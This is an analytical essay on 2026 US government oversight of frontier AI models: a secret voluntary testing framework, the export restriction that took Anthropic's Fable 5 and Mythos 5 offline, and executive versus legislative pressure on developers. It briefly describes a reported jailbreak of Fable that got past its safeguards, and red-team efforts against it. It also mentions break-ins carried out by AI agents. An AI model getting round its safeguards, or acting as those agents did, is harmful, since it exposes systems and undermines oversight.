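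### What the order asks for and what it rules out

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Because only cyber abilities count, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

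The order also told agencies to work with developers to design a voluntary framework. A developer could ask whether a model still in development was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next. Those partners would receive the model after the government's access period, so the public might wait longer than 30 days.

Under section 3(c), the section does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government merely for breaking the promise in 3(c). The Commerce Department did not need the order to restrict Anthropic's exports, and the order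 did not prevent the restrictions.

The order gives the NSA no right to see an unreleased model, so a developer can decline to share one before launch. Breaking Defense (2026) argued that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's part in the system. That is true of the benchmark, since the agency can set a threshold without anyone's consent and could presumably test a released model as any customer would.

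### The framework due in August

Agencies had until August 1 to finish the framework. In late July, Hess (2026) still listed whether the framework was truly voluntary as an unanswered question in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*. The White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the threshold for covered models but not the framework, though an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

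Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the unpublished White House framework, and on August 4 officials went through the current version with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Open-source developers were largely left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, and a coalition from left and right asked for the framework to be published. It was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

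The framework's secrecy weakens any threat from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned members in July that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part. Members who can't see the framework can't easily tell whether a developer has declined, but executive branch officials would know at once.

### Why Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

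Anthropic released Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, it received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it disabled the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

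A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that tells a particular company it needs a license for certain exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig knew of no earlier case of the government using export controls this way.

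The stated reason was national security. By Anthropic's account, the letter gave no details, and officials offered only verbal evidence that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, or get round its safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government may have known something it did not share. Schneider adds that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped trigger the letter.

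In the weeks before Fable's launch, Anthropic worked with the US government, UK AISI and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government then restricted the model anyway, reportedly prompted by a warning from outside that testing program. This is evidence that testing may not protect developers from the administration.

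The website All Things How claims, without giving a source, that the administration had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Anthropic's statement mentions no request to hold the model back, so the claim deserves little weight. If it is true, Anthropic accepted tests but refused that request, and the letter looks more like a penalty for defiance.

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced on June 30 that Commerce had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Forlini reports that the government worked with the company during that time to strengthen the models' security.

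### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk shortly before the company announced Mythos Preview. The label bars defense contractors from using the company's technology, according to Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic sued to overturn it. The two sides had clashed over limits Anthropic placed on the use of its models. The sticking points included autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, according to an interview with Dean Ball in the online magazine Persuasion.

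The two episodes show that this administration will punish a developer that alarms or opposes it, but the developer had not turned testers away in either case. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, feared that the June order could be used against companies in "any sort of conflict with the administration". A developer with the same fear might hand over its models just to stay on good terms with the administration. Anthropic's experience in June suggests that this goodwill may not last.

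### Whether officials approve releases

In Hyperdimensional, Ball called the June order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime." Under such a regime, a developer would need government consent before each launch. Some of the known cases fit that description better than others.

| Models | What officials did | Whether the launch waited |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Helped to test Fable, then restricted both three days after its launch | No, they intervened afterwards |
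| GPT-5.6 (June to July 2026) | Asked OpenAI to limit the first release | Yes, the broad launch came on July 9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July 2026) | Received the model before release | Google disclosed early access; Forlini reports no delay |
| New American models (September 2026) | Asked developers to keep them from UK AISI until US reviews ended | British testers waited 17 days |

GPT-5.6 is the strongest example for Ball's argument, but Fable was closer to a product recall. Officials had access to Fable before launch but objected only afterward, whereas under an approval system they would have objected before launch. Google's early access looks like the voluntary testing that the order describes. The September request concerned foreign testers, but it implies that American agencies expected to see new models first.

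In most of these cases, therefore, officials can stop a release when something alarms them, and developers have good reason to consult them beforehand, but "approval" is too strong a word for this. Ball has a stronger case when he complains that nobody knew the requirements.

Ball also predicted that the approach "will break the AI industry within three to six months", in a passage quoted by SmarterX. He assumed that only about 100 approved companies would be able to use the best models, and that investors had paid for data centers expecting to sell to the whole world. Anthropic had reached a valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion more than five months after the prediction, but officials had lifted the restrictions within three weeks, so the valuation doesn't show whether the industry could have survived them.

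### The case that testing will stay voluntary

The same order supports almost the opposite conclusion. Just Security argued that section 3(c) "slams the door" on the idea of an FDA for AI. Frazier and Rozenshtein had reached a similar view after reading a draft with the same disclaimer. A developer that accepts this reading can decline a test and cite the president's order in its defense.

Lawyers gave clients more cautious advice. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* lists mostly rewards as reasons to take part, such as a say in choosing trusted partners and credibility with national security agencies. Ropes & Gray warned that companies that sit out "may face informal pressure or reputational risk", particularly once rivals have joined. Neither firm had seen the framework or the export controls when it wrote, so these were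 forecasts.

Just Security acknowledges, as a complication to its own argument, that the order creates a government benchmark for telling when a model has become dangerous. A mandatory system would need such a benchmark, so a later president or Congress could make testing compulsory without having to develop the test.

The two readings are compatible because one concerns general rules and the other concerns how officials treat a particular company. Trump's refusal to compel testing makes a testing law less likely, since he could veto one, but it doesn't stop officials from sending a developer a letter about its latest model.

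### A voluntary accord and two task forces

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an accord with AI company leaders and called it morally binding. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised strong internal controls to monitor what their models can do, with internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year. An independent committee is to oversee those teams and judge whether the companies are honoring the accord. According to the White House, the goal is for the committee to meet by January 31, 2027.

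These promises concern the companies' own controls and private auditors. A developer could keep all of them without giving CAISI or the NSA a model, and it would face no legal penalty for breaking them. Trump praised self-regulation at the signing and, iDNES.cz reports, maintains that nobody can slow AI development. The companies can also cite the accord to the new Congress, which first meets a few weeks before the committee's deadline.

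The administration has meanwhile organized to act against particular companies. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). The force began work on a 120-day timetable and told the labs to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

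The Justice Department then announced a task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving advanced AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* notes that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open investigations or seek charges. The June order had already directed the attorney general to prioritize computer crimes committed with AI agents. After the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, a developer might reasonably worry more about prosecution than about any bill in Congress. The reach of existing law is uncertain, however, because the Supreme Court read the main computer crime statute narrowly in 2021, as Ropes & Gray points out.

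Both task forces direct their pressure at accidents and misuse. A developer could reduce its exposure by finding flaws before release. That gives it a reason to want good testers, but it could hire private ones.

### Executive and legislative threats compared

| | Executive pressure | A threatened act of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours, in Anthropic's case | Months or years |
| Legal durability | Depends on existing powers, which a court may read narrowly | Lasts until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down |
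| Predictability | A classified threshold, a secret framework and a letter without details | A public text, though amendments can change it |
| Reversibility | Officials can withdraw it at once | Repeal takes another act |

Speed matters because a law passed in two years would affect a later model, while an export restriction affects the one on sale now. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flagship model earns $20 million a day. Losing it for 18 days, as Anthropic lost Fable, would cost $360 million. If refusing a test raised the chance of such a restriction from 5 to 15 percent, cooperating would save the developer an expected $36 million, enough to justify testing that costs $30 million. But if officials respond to jailbreak reports regardless of cooperation, the chance might be 10 percent in both cases, and cooperating would save nothing. What is known about Fable better fits this second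 scenario.

Executive pressure has weaker legal foundations than a statute, but a developer may not have time to challenge it in court. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's label, which could have lasted for years. It obeyed the export directive, which it called a misunderstanding, and the controls ended in less than three weeks. Comcast could spend two years fighting the FCC in court because its network would still earn money afterward, but a frontier model might be obsolete by then.

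Unpredictability could make developers more cooperative, since they can't tell what will offend, but it is a poor way to get any particular behavior from them. The letter to Anthropic, for example, included no explanation of what the company could have done differently. Developers can at least learn from a bill what legislators want, even if the bill will never pass.

Officials can easily withdraw a restriction, so they have less reason to hesitate before imposing one. They can also reward a company that complies, which a legislature can hardly do with a statute that binds the whole industry. The release of Fable after Anthropic and the government had worked on its security resembles what Ayres and Braithwaite call forgiveness, although officials had started near the top of the enforcement pyramid.

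The same flexibility means that a developer can't count on any settlement to last. Trump rescinded President Biden's order on AI less than 15 months after it was issued, and a future president could rescind the June order or use it more aggressively. On the evening it shut down Fable, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law creating such a process would give Anthropic some of what it asked for, even if a legislator proposed it as a threat.
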